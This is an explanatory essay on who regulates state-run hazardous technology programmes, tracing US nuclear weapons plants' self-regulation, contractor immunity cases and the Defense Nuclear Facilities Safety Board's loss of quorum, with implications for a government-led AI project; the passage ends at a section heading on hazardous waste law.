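# Who Regulates the State's Own Technology: Nuclear, Space and AI Programmes

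## How rules for private developers stop at the state

Governments control hazardous technologies mainly through licensing. A company needs a licence to run a nuclear reactor, launch a rocket or export a satellite, and the regulator can inspect its work, fine it or shut it down. Governments also build reactors, rockets and weapons for themselves, using their own staff or private contractors. When they do, many of the rules for private developers do not apply, or the agency running the programme enforces them on itself, which political scientists call self-regulation.

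Companies train the most capable AI models today, and legislators have written their rules with companies in mind. The European Union's AI Act, for example, excludes military and national security uses. Yet some policymakers want the state to develop AI itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, notes calls for a government-led effort like the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. A common objection to the nuclear comparison is that private industry dominates AI, whereas the state controlled nuclear technology from the start. A state-run AI project would remove that difference. It would also be a problem for the proposals in Hatz's review that take the American nuclear regulator as a model for AI safety, because that regulator has wide powers over commercial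 plants but very few over the government's own.

### One reactor, two owners

A company that plans to build a small power reactor in the United States must hold a licence under section 101 of the *Atomic Energy Act*, the 1954 statute that governs civilian nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that owns no power reactors, reviews the design and can either refuse a licence or grant one with conditions. NRC inspectors visit the site, and the company must report certain defects and accidents to the NRC.

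If inspectors find that the company skipped a safety test, the NRC can issue a notice of violation, which identifies the requirement and the breach and normally calls for a written reply. The NRC's *Program Overview* describes fines and orders as heavier sanctions. According to an older edition, officials normally choose between no fine, a base amount and double that amount. The company has 30 days to pay or contest the fine, after which the NRC may reduce it or impose it by order, and the company may ask for a hearing. If the problem continues, the NRC can order the company to stop a practice, or close the reactor by suspending or revoking its licence. It also publishes its more serious cases, including those against individuals, under the heading *Issued Significant Enforcement Actions*. The NRC has discretion over these sanctions because its enforcement policy is not a regulation and the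 commissioners may depart from it.

If the US Energy Department takes over the project, keeping the same site and engineers and the company as its contractor, the project no longer needs a licence. Section 110 of the Act (*42 USC 2140*) excludes facilities that a firm builds or runs "under contract with and for the account of the Commission". This was the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons plants and licensed civilian reactors until Congress abolished it in 1974. Its licensing role passed to the NRC, while its plants and laboratories, along with the exclusion, passed to a body that the Energy Department absorbed three years later. A separate exclusion covers reactors that the Department of Defense acquires under the Act's military chapter, including their use by the department's contractors.

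The other steps depended on the licence. No outside body now has to approve the reactor before it starts, and department staff do the inspecting. The contractor reports to the department, which is also its customer. The department decides what the public learns, within the limits of general disclosure law. It can cut the contractor's fee, but a fine on the department itself would only move public money from one account to another. The reactor can still be closed if the officials who want it finished decide to close it, or if the President or Congress overrules them. Environmental statutes may still apply to the site, and Congress can withhold the budget.

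GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in *Department of Energy* (1998) that the Department of Energy relied on its own staff for the safety of nearly all its research and nuclear facilities. In 1996 the department had endorsed a plan to hand safety over to outside regulators within ten years, but by late 1997 it had cut this back to a two-year trial at six to ten sites.

### Six ways a rule is lost

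The reactor example is the simplest case. The legislature left the government's own facilities out of the statute, so nobody breaks the law when those facilities don't follow it. A national security exemption, a clause that takes military, defence or intelligence work out of a law's scope, has the same effect for a narrower set of activities.

In other cases the statute does cover the agency, but sovereign immunity blocks enforcement. Under this rule nobody can sue or fine a government unless it has consented by law. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act generally allows individuals to sue the federal government for harm, but it makes exceptions for officials' discretionary decisions and for harm from combat in wartime. In 1950 the Supreme Court held in *Feres v. United States* that the Act also does not cover injuries to members of the armed forces in the course of their service.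 An agency can therefore owe a duty of care to people it harms without ever having to pay them.

A private firm can share the state's exemption when it works as a government contractor. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine copilot, survived a helicopter crash off Virginia Beach in 1983 but could not get out, and drowned. The escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, and a jury awarded him $725,000, but the Court of Appeals threw the award out. Congress had passed no statute to protect military contractors from such suits, but five of the nine justices held that federal interests could protect them anyway, reasoning that a contractor who faced liability would either refuse to build what the government specified or raise its price. Under their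 test, a contractor is protected if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned the government of any danger that the contractor knew about and the government did not. The justices sent the case back for the lower court to clarify whether a jury could still find for Boyle's father under this test.

The government contractor defence depends on what the government chose. In *Boyle*, the justices gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. The government has no particular interest in how the hatch on such a helicopter opens, so the manufacturer gets no protection. *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940) had already protected a builder whose work on government dikes washed away 95 acres of a landowner's property, because the builder had carried out a project that Congress validly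 authorised. Reed Smith's *Government Contracts Litigation Reporter* (2008) noted that lower courts later applied *Boyle* to nonmilitary products too.

In 2026 the Supreme Court tightened the limits on contractors' defences. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor "Immunity" Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026) reports the unanimous February ruling in *GEO Group v. Menocal* that *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defence to liability, not immunity from suit. A contractor who loses the point before trial must therefore wait until the end of the case to appeal. The Court decided *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* in April. A suicide bomber whom Fluor employed had wounded a soldier, Winston Hencely, on an American base in Afghanistan, and Hencely blamed the company's poor supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor...*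 (2026) describes a 6–3 decision that *Boyle* does not protect a contractor who fails to follow the government's instructions. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al* adds that, unless a statute provides otherwise, a contractor ordinarily has a constitutional defence only against a suit over exactly what the government asked for. This limit helps claimants least where the danger lies in the government's own design. It also does not affect section 110, a statute that lifts the licence requirement however the contractor behaves.

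Secrecy can prevent enforcement of a rule that is still in force. An inspector without a security clearance cannot enter a classified facility, and a court cannot weigh evidence that the government withholds. People who live nearby may not know enough to complain. The government's fear of disclosure may be sincere. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Hencely*, argued that a trial could expose sensitive combat documents and take service members away from their duties.

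A waiver is more visible, since the statute applies but allows a president or minister to lift it for a particular programme, usually in the name of national security or an emergency. Opponents then have a document to contest, though the person who signs it often leads the government that wants the work done. Agencies can also ask legislators for an exemption. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of environmental court cases over its Tellico Dam and then won an exemption through legislation, as Konisky and Teodoro (2015) recount in *When Governments Regulate Governments*.

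Finally, a regulator may remain in place but lose the means to act. A government can leave seats on a commission empty until the commission lacks a quorum, cut inspection staff, or dismiss members for their decisions. A funding gap can unintentionally have some of the same effects. During one lapse in appropriations, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced that it had ceased normal operations. It continued critical health and safety functions and other designated work, including tasks under Executive Order 14300, a 2025 presidential order on reforming the NRC.

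### Do agencies obey the rules that still bind them?

In their 1977 essay *Can the government regulate itself?*, James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal doubted that it could when one government agency has to change the behaviour of another. Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, sorts their reasons into four. First, a regulator cannot cut off another agency's funds. Second, the other agency has competing goals, such as cheap electricity for the poor, which it can set against clean air. Third, the regulator does not control the other agency's budget or personnel. Fourth, each side can find allies elsewhere in government, and courts cannot settle disputes between agencies because, according to Wilson and Rachal, most constitutional scholars think this would violate the separation of powers.

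Konisky and Teodoro turned this into a theory with two inequalities. The first is that an organisation complies when compliance costs less than the penalties and other losses it expects from a violation. Compliance is more expensive for government agencies, because managers must win the money through politics, while a firm can often pass the cost on to customers. Agencies also lose less by violating, because they face a lower risk of penalty, succeed more often on appeal, and have no shareholders or market share to lose. The second inequality is that a regulator punishes a violation when tolerating it would harm the regulator more than imposing a penalty that legislators or courts might overturn. The theory therefore predicts that regulators will be more lenient with agencies than with firms.

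They tested this on American clean air and drinking water law, using records from about 3,100 power plants, 1,000 hospitals and 4,300 water utilities, both public and private. Public power plants and hospitals were 9 per cent more likely than private ones to be out of compliance with the air rules and 20 per cent more likely to have committed high-priority violations, according to a summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governments are more likely than businesses to break pollution regulations* (2015). In absolute terms, the gaps were around one percentage point. For water utilities, the clearest difference was in monitoring, where the average utility committed 0.69 violations a year and public ownership added about 0.18. Regulators also punished public violators less. Konisky said in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*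 (2015) that when agencies break the rules, "the government is less likely to come down hard on them".

It is unclear how far these findings apply to a weapons laboratory, because most of the public bodies in the data were local and only 15 of the power plants were federal. The results on punishment were also more mixed when the two researchers separated the levels of government. Koppell objects more generally that Wilson and Rachal drew all their examples from public bodies, so they could not show that private ones are any easier to regulate. His own small comparison of case studies found no dramatic differences between the two, apart from a distinct culture and a different role for judges. The evidence suggests that bringing an agency under the law narrows the gap between public and private bodies without closing it.

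### Four powers, and who holds them

To compare programmes as different as a submarine reactor and a spacecraft, it helps to ask who outside the programme can stop the work, inspect it, publish findings about it or punish a breach. The same body does not always hold all these powers. An inspector who cannot publish depends on the goodwill of the people who receive the report. An auditor may be able to publish but still need someone with authority to read the report in time to stop the work.

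The holders of these powers fall into four types, though real institutions are often mixtures.

| Form of oversight | Stop | Inspect | Publish | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External regulator: outside the programme's chain of command | Yes, usually through a licence | Yes | Usually | Where the law allows fines or prosecution |
| External adviser: outside the programme, without power to order | No, only recommend | Yes | Depends on its statute and on secrecy | No |
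| Independent internal regulator: inside the same ministry or service, separate from those responsible for schedule and cost | Yes, unless a common superior overrules it | Yes | Usually only with the ministry's consent | Can withdraw approval or refer staff for discipline |
| Self-regulation: the agency sets and enforces its own rules | Only the agency itself | The agency's own staff | As the agency chooses | The agency disciplines its own staff and contractors |

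An independent internal regulator and self-regulation are the hardest arrangements to tell apart from outside. Much depends on who appoints the safety chief, who can dismiss them, and whether they have equal standing with the person in charge of the schedule. Koppell points to a concern among scholars that a regulator's risk of capture, or coming to serve those it oversees, may depend on whether it oversees one organisation or many, and an internal regulator often oversees only one.

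### Why exempt the state at all?

Critics sometimes underrate the case for exempting state programmes. A weapons programme has secrets that would help an enemy, and every outside inspector is one more person who could reveal them. In a war or a race with a rival, months spent on a licence may lead to more deaths than the licence prevents. Military command also needs a single decision-maker, and a civilian regulator that can ground an aircraft or shut down a reactor at sea shares that command without being accountable for the outcome. Ministers are accountable to legislators and ultimately to voters, so a democracy has good reason to let them, rather than an appointed board or a jury, weigh safety against defence. *Boyle* rests on a similar idea, that a state court should not penalise a firm for delivering a design the government had chosen. Taxpayers, whom the regulator is supposed to protect,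 would also pay any fines imposed on a state programme.

One objection to exempting state programmes is that they then judge their own risks. The people who estimate the chance of an accident will miss a deadline if the estimate is high, while much of the harm would fall on workers and neighbours who had no say. Accountability through ministers is a weak remedy because a minister learns about the danger mostly from the programme itself, and secrecy keeps legislators and journalists from checking what the minister hears. A careless company still faces pressure from insurers, competitors and shareholders if its regulator fails to act. A state programme faces few such pressures, so it arguably needs an outside check more than the company does.

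None of the arguments for exemption justifies a full exemption. Secrecy is a reason to give inspectors security clearances and keep some of their findings classified. Urgency is a reason to have a regulator that decides quickly. Only the need for unified command is a direct argument against letting an outsider stop the work, and it doesn't rule out inspection.

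## American nuclear weapons plants and their safety board

The exemption in section 110 matters most at the plants that make and maintain American nuclear weapons. The Energy Department owns these plants, private contractors run them, and the NRC has almost no authority over them. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) counted about 100 defence nuclear facilities at ten active sites. They include the plutonium facility at Los Alamos in New Mexico and the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and take apart warheads.

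One outside agency, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, specialises in the safety of American nuclear weapons plants. Congress created it in 1988. The board can inspect the plants and publish its findings, but it can only advise the energy secretary. It should have five members, but in October 2025 it fell to one.

Weapons plants and commercial reactors share many hazards, and one agency oversaw both from 1954 to 1974. Their safety rules diverged because Congress required licences only for the commercial reactors.

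### The producer as its own regulator

Offenhauer (2009), in *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, traces the plants' self-regulation to the Manhattan Project. Her history is a Library of Congress study that the board commissioned, and it is more favourable to the board than some later assessments. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the project from 1942 and secretly built its main sites at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state. The government owned the sites and hired companies to operate them. Private firms employed about seven in eight of the wartime workers.

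No other agency checked the project's safety. The project's leaders passed on the scientists' knowledge of radiation as it developed, along with the contractors' experience of industrial and chemical safety. People on site had wide discretion in applying both.

After the war, Congress debated whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission with five commissioners, which took over the plants in January 1947 and kept the contractors. The Act required the commission to produce nuclear weapons and allowed it to set whatever safety standards it considered "necessary or desirable to protect health" in producing them. Congress didn't specify how the commission should regulate itself, and the commission kept the whole process internal, as the Army had.

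The Act gave the commission's weapons work priority over its other duty, and the commission spent about 70 per cent of its money on weapons development in its first 15 years. Most commissioners came from law, business or management, so they relied on committees of scientists for technical advice, but were free to ignore it.

Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had more power over the commission than any other outside body. Its nine senators and nine representatives had jurisdiction over every atomic bill, including those that authorised the commission's budget, so they could in principle have stopped work at a plant by refusing the money. But the committee became a champion of commercial nuclear power. It was also the only congressional committee with nuclear responsibilities until Congress disbanded it in 1977, so a legislator who was worried about Hanford had no other committee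 to turn to.

### Licences for commercial reactors only

By 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had built up a large stockpile of nuclear weapons, and President Eisenhower and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted private companies to develop nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly by letting utilities own reactors and see technical information that had been secret. Congress still wanted some control over what utilities did with both, and the government kept that control by licensing them.

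The weapons plants did not seem to need licensing because the government already owned them. According to Offenhauer, Congress did not treat their regulation as a matter that required a change in the law. Congress therefore never found that the plants were safe enough to operate without a licence. It assumed that government ownership protected the public as well as licensing would, although the government was also the producer.

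For some years the difference had little effect. The commission's staff reviewed commercial and military reactors case by case. They had no clear definition of a safe design and relied on what experts agreed at the time. The commercial and military programmes also shared a group of outside scientists, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. In 1957 Congress required this committee to review every application to build or operate a nuclear power plant. The committee also periodically reviewed some defence reactors, including those at Savannah River in South Carolina, but no law obliged the commission to act on its findings.

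Licensing then began to change the civilian side. An agency that grants or refuses a licence needs reasons it can defend in public, so the commission worked during the 1960s to put its safety requirements in writing. The regulatory staff had to process applications and check that operators kept to the terms, so it grew and became more unified. The public also gained the right to ask for a hearing on a licence and to receive notice of proposed regulations and comment on them.

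The weapons plants did not go through an application process, and their neighbours could not request hearings. A safety expert who disagreed with a plant's practices could tell the commission, but usually nothing more happened.

In the late 1940s the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers considered whether a reactor needed a sealed concrete structure to contain radioactivity after an accident, or whether distance from towns and filtered ventilation would be enough. They accepted distance and filters for the military's early large reactors, but later called for containment at commercial plants. Licensing explains only part of this difference, because Hanford also covered nearly 600 square miles, while utilities wanted their reactors near their customers. Distance did not protect the workers on the site, however, and people living downwind had no proceeding in which to challenge the decision.

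The commission's handling of waste is harder to defend. In 1948 a 12-member advisory board surveyed health and safety across the plants. It warned that the existing methods of disposal, in tanks, burial grounds or the sea, would present "the gravest of problems" if they continued for decades. The board asked for more research and clearer managerial responsibility for safety. The commission did not have to reply, and the plants went on storing and burying waste. By the end of the Cold War they held millions of gallons of highly radioactive liquid in tanks, and contamination had spread widely through soil and groundwater. A regulator could have insisted on a response to the warning, though licensing might not have solved the problem, since the civilian industry also had no permanent way to dispose of its most radioactive waste.

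### The commission splits, and the plants close

By the early 1970s many critics objected that the Atomic Energy Commission was both promoting nuclear power and regulating it. Congress responded by splitting up the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The regulatory staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards moved to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), while the weapons plants ended up in the Energy Department. The Act gave the NRC licensing power over a few government facilities, such as certain demonstration reactors and stores for high-level waste, but not over weapons production.

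Congress had thus recognised the conflict of interest and removed it for the utilities, but left it in place for the weapons plants. The split arguably made things worse at the plants, because the staff with the most regulatory experience now worked for a different agency.

Secrecy hid much of what had happened at the weapons plants until the second half of the 1980s. In 1986 the Department of Energy released about 19,000 pages of Hanford's historical records, from which local people learned that the site had released large amounts of radioactive iodine in the 1940s. Operators had released some of it deliberately in December 1949, in an event known as the Green Run. The Chernobyl accident, also in 1986, raised public alarm about reactors. In 1987 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the department's production reactors and found that officials relied almost entirely on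 contractors to identify safety problems. The committee recommended independent outside oversight.

The department shut Hanford's last production reactor for safety work in January 1987, and by the end of summer 1988 the Savannah River reactors were also idle. Offenhauer notes that all the major production facilities were out of service for safety reasons when the safety board began work in 1989. An agency that regulates itself can therefore stop its own work, though the department did so after decades of operation and under heavy outside pressure.

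### The compromise of 1988

By 1988 Congress was arguing mostly about how much power an outside safety body should have. Supporters of a strong body pointed to contamination at the plants and the public's loss of trust in the Department of Energy. Opponents feared that a regulator would insist on safety improvements however much they reduced weapons production, an outcome some called "unilateral disarmament". They also doubted that an ordinary regulator could handle the technical problems of the nuclear arsenal. The Cold War was ending, but nobody yet knew how many new weapons the country would need.

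The opponents had a practical concern. The Savannah River reactors made tritium, a radioactive gas used in warheads, about half of which decays every 12 years, so an agency that could keep those reactors closed would, over time, have had some control over the size of the arsenal. But poor safety had already stopped production by the time Congress voted. Defence planners had lost output because nobody had made the department fix its plants earlier.

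Congress settled on an expert board that cannot give orders. The President appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Members may not work for the Energy Department or its contractors, or have a significant financial interest in either.

The board reviews the department's safety standards and how the plants apply them, from design to decommissioning. It can investigate accidents and practices, hold hearings, summon witnesses and demand documents. The department and its contractors must give it prompt access to facilities, staff and information. The board can also require the department to report on a specific safety question. Its authority does not cover naval propulsion, the transport of nuclear explosives or the safety of the weapons themselves.

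The board's strongest tool is a formal recommendation to the energy secretary. Counsel Stack's *Board recommendations* reproduces the section of the statute that sets out the procedure:

1. At least 30 days before it issues a recommendation, the board sends the secretary a draft, on which the secretary may comment.
2. The board issues the final recommendation and publishes it for public comment.
3. The secretary has 45 days from publication to accept or reject it in writing, in whole or in part. The board can allow up to 45 days more.
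4. If the secretary rejects any part, the board either reaffirms or revises it. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and report to Congress.
5. For whatever the secretary accepts, the department writes an implementation plan, normally within 90 days. It should finish the work within a year of sending the plan, or explain the delay to Congress.

If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to the public, its recommendation also goes to the President, who makes the decision. Even after accepting a recommendation, the secretary can avoid carrying it out by reporting to the President and Congress that the work is impracticable for budgetary reasons or would prevent the department from meeting the year's requirements for the weapons stockpile.

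The procedure makes it hard for a secretary to ignore a warning quietly, as the commission did in 1948. The secretary can still refuse the board's advice, but must do so in writing, give reasons and face the congressional committees that approve the budget. How much a refusal hurts the secretary depends on whether those committees care.

### Fines for the contractors

Nearly six weeks before it created the board, Congress gave the department a new power to punish its contractors. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 had protected the nuclear industry from ruinous accident claims. Reactor owners carried $60 million of private insurance, the most they could buy, and the government covered up to $500 million more. The government gave similar protection to the contractors at its own plants, so they had little to fear from a lawsuit even if their own carelessness caused the accident.

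The Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988 kept contractors' protection against liability for nuclear accidents, but allowed the Department of Energy to fine those that broke its nuclear safety rules. The maximum fine was $100,000 a day for each violation, and the department has since raised it for inflation. Contractors and their staff could also face criminal prosecution for knowing and wilful violations. Congress exempted several non-profit operators from the fines, including the University of California, which then ran the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories. In 2005 Congress ended the exemption for new contracts, but capped a non-profit's fines at the fees it earned in a year.

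The fines give the department more control over its contractors, but they don't make its oversight independent. The department writes the rules, investigates breaches and sets the penalties, and it cannot use fines to penalise its own officials' decisions on schedule or budget. The safety board has no part in this process. Of the four powers, the board can inspect and publish. The department keeps the power to punish and, in normal circumstances, to stop work, except where state and federal environmental law applies.

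Congress intended this arrangement. The mission clause in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* describes the energy secretary as "operator and regulator" of the defence nuclear facilities. The law still combines the two roles, as it did in 1946, but adds an outside adviser.

### The board argues against a regulator

In the mid-1990s the compromise looked as if it might end. An advisory committee that the department had set up recommended in 1995 that outside agencies regulate nearly all of its nuclear safety. The department endorsed a ten-year plan to make this change, then cut it back to a small trial. In November 1997 Congress asked the safety board which facilities should stay under the board, which should go to an outside regulator, and what NRC regulation would cost.

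The board replied in November 1998 that Congress should leave oversight of the weapons plants unchanged. It argued that a full regulator would add considerable cost and could interfere with national security work, with little gain in safety. The plants were also unlike the power reactors the NRC knew. Many were one of a kind, and in some of them workers handled plutonium next to high explosives. An explosion could scatter the nuclear material, so the risk there depends on the process as well as the amount of material.

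GAO disagreed in the same year, objecting to the department's reliance on its own staff and to the lack of a clear strategy for moving to outside regulation. In 2025 it suggested that by putting the safety board outside the department, Congress may have been acknowledging that internal overseers might trade off safety against the programme's goals.

The board had an interest in the outcome, since an outside regulator would have taken over much of its work. Its argument about expertise is still serious, because the NRC had little experience with explosives. But expertise can move between agencies, as it did in 1974, and Congress could have given the board the power to issue orders. The cost argument is harder to judge, because a comparison of regulatory budgets leaves out the cost of contamination that a regulator might have prevented. The department dropped its plan for outside regulation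 in 1999, and the board remained an adviser.

### What advice has achieved

Successive energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation the board made in its first 20 years, according to Offenhauer. This is impressive for a body that cannot give orders, but it may overstate the board's influence, because a board that wants to keep its authority has a reason to recommend only what a secretary is likely to accept. Carrying out a recommendation can also take years after it is accepted. In 2020 the board recommended changes to the Department of Energy's nuclear safety requirements. The Department of Energy (2026) reported that it had completed 11 of the 17 steps in its plan by the start of fiscal 2025, and it notified the board of delays to three items during that year.

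Pantex is a better example of success. In 2019 the board recommended that the plant deal with accidents for which it lacked adequate controls. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that runs the weapons programme, replaced ceilings in buildings where workers handle nuclear explosives, because falling debris could have set one off. It also added controls against accidental detonation. DNFSB's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) describes these changes and says the board closed the recommendation in January 2025, although some problems with one type of bomb remained unresolved.

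Some of the board's work needs no formal recommendation. Its staff found that new fire suppression systems at Pantex had cast-iron fittings, which tend to fail in earthquakes. The board had raised a similar concern at Los Alamos in 2016. In April 2024 it advised the department to warn all its sites, and the department did so in January 2025. The staff then checked the specifications for other projects and asked about a plutonium plant under construction at Savannah River. Its design included the same fittings, and the contractors removed them from the design before any were installed. The board chose these examples to support a request for money, so they are probably among its best.

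In other cases the Department of Energy has answered the board and changed little. The department revised its standard for analysing the hazards of nuclear facilities in 2014, but some plants still use a version from 1994. In December 2024 the board asked when those plants would adopt the new version. The department replied in June 2025 that it had no department-wide schedule and considered the older method acceptable. The board got an answer, as Congress intended when it created the reporting requirement, but an NRC inspector with the same concern could have asked for an order.

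Earthquakes are also a concern at an underground laboratory in Nevada, where scientists test plutonium with high explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Geologists have known since at least 1989 that faults run through the tunnels. In 2024 the board wrote to the energy secretary that nobody had established whether the faults were active. In December of that year the department replied that the NNSA was making plans to investigate. Nuclear Power Daily's *Safety panel flags seismic risks at Nevada nuclear weapons lab* (2026) reports that, according to the board, there had still been no substantive action. The board's engineers fear that a quake could topple equipment onto an experiment and set it off. The department plans to expand the laboratory, which would allow more frequent tests.

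The board keeps inspectors at five of the ten sites and publishes their weekly reports, so outsiders can learn about a problem without waiting for a formal letter. In fiscal 2025 the Department of Energy gave the board more than 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests. All of the board's other work depends on this access, which the department tried to restrict in 2018.

### The 2018 order

In 2017 the safety board's chairman, Sean Sullivan, privately proposed that the White House abolish or shrink the board, and he resigned early the next year. Two outside assessments in 2018, one by the National Academy of Public Administration, found that hostility among the members was damaging morale and the board's work.

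In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, on how its staff and contractors should deal with the board. The order defined public health and safety as the health and safety of people outside the site boundary, which left out the workers, who would be closest to an accident. It also excluded facilities the department rated as less hazardous, and allowed officials to withhold documents written before a decision was made. Department officials said they were updating a 2001 manual and clarifying who was responsible for what. The board objected that the order conflicted with its statute, and held public hearings on the order.

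The restriction on early documents interfered with the board's central role as an adviser. An adviser has the most influence before officials choose a design and sign contracts. If the board sees only final decisions, its advice comes when changes cost the most.

The board could not overrule the order, but Congress could, and in December 2019 it amended the statute. The amendment expressly added the health and safety of employees and contractors at the plants to the board's mission and strengthened the board's right of access. The department issued a revised order, 140.1A, in June 2020. The two agencies still disagreed about what it meant, and in October 2020 GAO found that they had not worked together effectively to clarify their roles. According to GAO, they later signed a memorandum of understanding on access to facilities, people and information.

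The board got its access back because enough legislators took its side. Its own legal powers would not have been enough.

### A board of one

In December 2019, Congress also stopped allowing members to serve past the end of their terms while waiting for a successor, and this later hurt the board. Board officials told GAO that the purpose was to replace members who could not work together. A member may now stay on only if the board would otherwise lose its quorum of three.

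New members did not arrive quickly enough to replace the old ones. Both members GAO interviewed in 2025 said their nomination and confirmation had taken more than a year. A five-year term begins when the previous one ends, even if the seat is empty, so a slow confirmation also shortens the time a member can serve. The board has not had five members since 2017. It lacked a quorum from October 2023 to July 2024 and lost its quorum again in January 2025, when the chair left.

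In 2022 Congress allowed the board's chair to use the board's powers for up to a year after it loses its quorum, in consultation with another member. To issue a recommendation or open an investigation, the chair must also notify Congress, wait 30 days and obtain the other member's agreement. This seems to have worked at first, since the board issued its most recent recommendation, on the transport of radioactive materials around Los Alamos, in January 2024, when it had only two members.

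The acting chairman, Thomas Summers, reached the end of his second term on 18 October 2025. He had to leave because the board no longer had a quorum for him to preserve. Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025) reported that Patricia Lee became acting chair and the only member.

The effect on the board's legal powers is as follows:

| Power | Three or more members | Two members, first year without a quorum | One member |
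|---|---|---|---|
| Formal recommendation that the secretary must answer | Yes | Yes, if the second member agrees and after notice to Congress | No |
| New formal investigation | Yes | Yes, on the same conditions | No |
| Public hearing | Yes | Yes | The statute appears to allow it, but board officials told GAO that it could not hold one |
| Reporting requirement | Yes | Yes, by the chair in consultation with the second member | Senior officials, under a delegation from Summers |
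| Site inspections and published staff reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the staff |

Accounts differ on when the board lost its power to make recommendations. The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington state, gave January 2026, when the board's year without a quorum would run out. GAO (2025) warned that the board could lose the power in October 2025, when it would be down to one member. The wording of the U.S. Code supports the earlier date, because a chair serving alone has no other member to consult or reach agreement with. On either reading, the board has been unable to make recommendations since January 2026.

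After a year without a quorum, the board can offer only what GAO described as "non-binding advice". Its formal recommendations were never binding either, but the secretary of energy had to answer them in public and explain to Congress any refusal to accept them. That duty has lapsed, and it was most of what the 1988 compromise had given the board instead of the power to give orders.

The board's staff have kept working since Acting Chairman Thomas A. Summers left. DNFSB's *Acting Chairman Thomas A. Summers Concludes Tenure* (2025) explains that he first delegated limited powers to senior officials, including the power to issue reporting requirements. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, notes that the board had sent the department a report on the plutonium facility at Los Alamos only eight days before he left. ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB plans to remain active safety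 monitor, it stresses in DOE letter* reports that the board told the energy secretary, Chris Wright, that it would remain active on safety. Department officials had assured GAO that the board's membership did not affect their daily dealings with it. But this cooperation depends on the department's goodwill. A secretary who wanted to resist could argue that officials cannot use a power that Congress gave to the board, and board officials worry that the department will take their letters less seriously without a full board behind them.

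The board's immediate problem was empty seats rather than money. Congress gave it $42 million for fiscal 2026, and the White House asked for $45 million for 2027, partly because of the growing weapons workload, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026). The request would pay for 120 full-time posts, including those of the board members.

The President and the Senate fill the board's seats. If a seat stays empty for 180 days after a term ends, the President must nominate someone or explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The law has no penalty beyond further reports. ANA (2025), a network of groups that campaign on the weapons sites, said the board had sent the President a list of possible nominees from both parties. ANA urged Republicans on the committee to press for an appointment.

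The department's capacity to regulate itself has shrunk at the same time. Defense Daily's *GAO: NNSA Workforce Shrank Nearly 12%* reports that the NNSA's federal staff fell from 1,991 to 1,755 between early fiscal 2025 and early 2026, while its workload reached its highest level since the Cold War. At Hanford, the department lost 96 of the 305 employees who oversee the contractors' clean-up work. *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* (Cary, 2026) adds that GAO found 59 vacancies important to safety across the clean-up programme nationwide. Officials told GAO that the vacancies had not yet stopped any work, which is only partly reassuring because a plant can keep running with too few people to check it.

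DNFSB's *Press Releases* listed no new member up to the end of April 2026. Unless the Senate has confirmed someone since, the board will end 2026 with Lee as its only member, two short of a quorum. Her term expires in October 2027, and the law bars her from a second one because the Senate confirmed her less than two years into the first. She also cannot stay on to preserve a quorum, because the board no longer has one. If nobody joins her before her term expires, the board will have no members.

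## Hazardous waste law at Rocky Flats and Groom Lake

The safety board can only advise, but environmental law gives outsiders stronger powers over some of the same plants. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) of 1976 covers hazardous waste from its production to its disposal. Anyone who stores, treats or disposes of such waste needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), or from a state that runs an approved programme. The Act also applies to federal agencies. Each agency must give the EPA an inventory of its waste sites, the EPA must inspect federal waste facilities every year, and the public has a right to see the results. Citizens can sue an agency that breaks the rules, or the EPA if it neglects its duties.

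Cases at two secret sites tested the Act. At Rocky Flats, near Denver, Rockwell International made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons for the Energy Department. The other site was an Air Force base near Groom Lake in Nevada, often called Area 51. The Air Force would not disclose what it did there. Rockwell was convicted of crimes. The workers' lawsuit over Groom Lake led to an inspection, but it never went to trial.

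### Did waste law reach a weapons plant?

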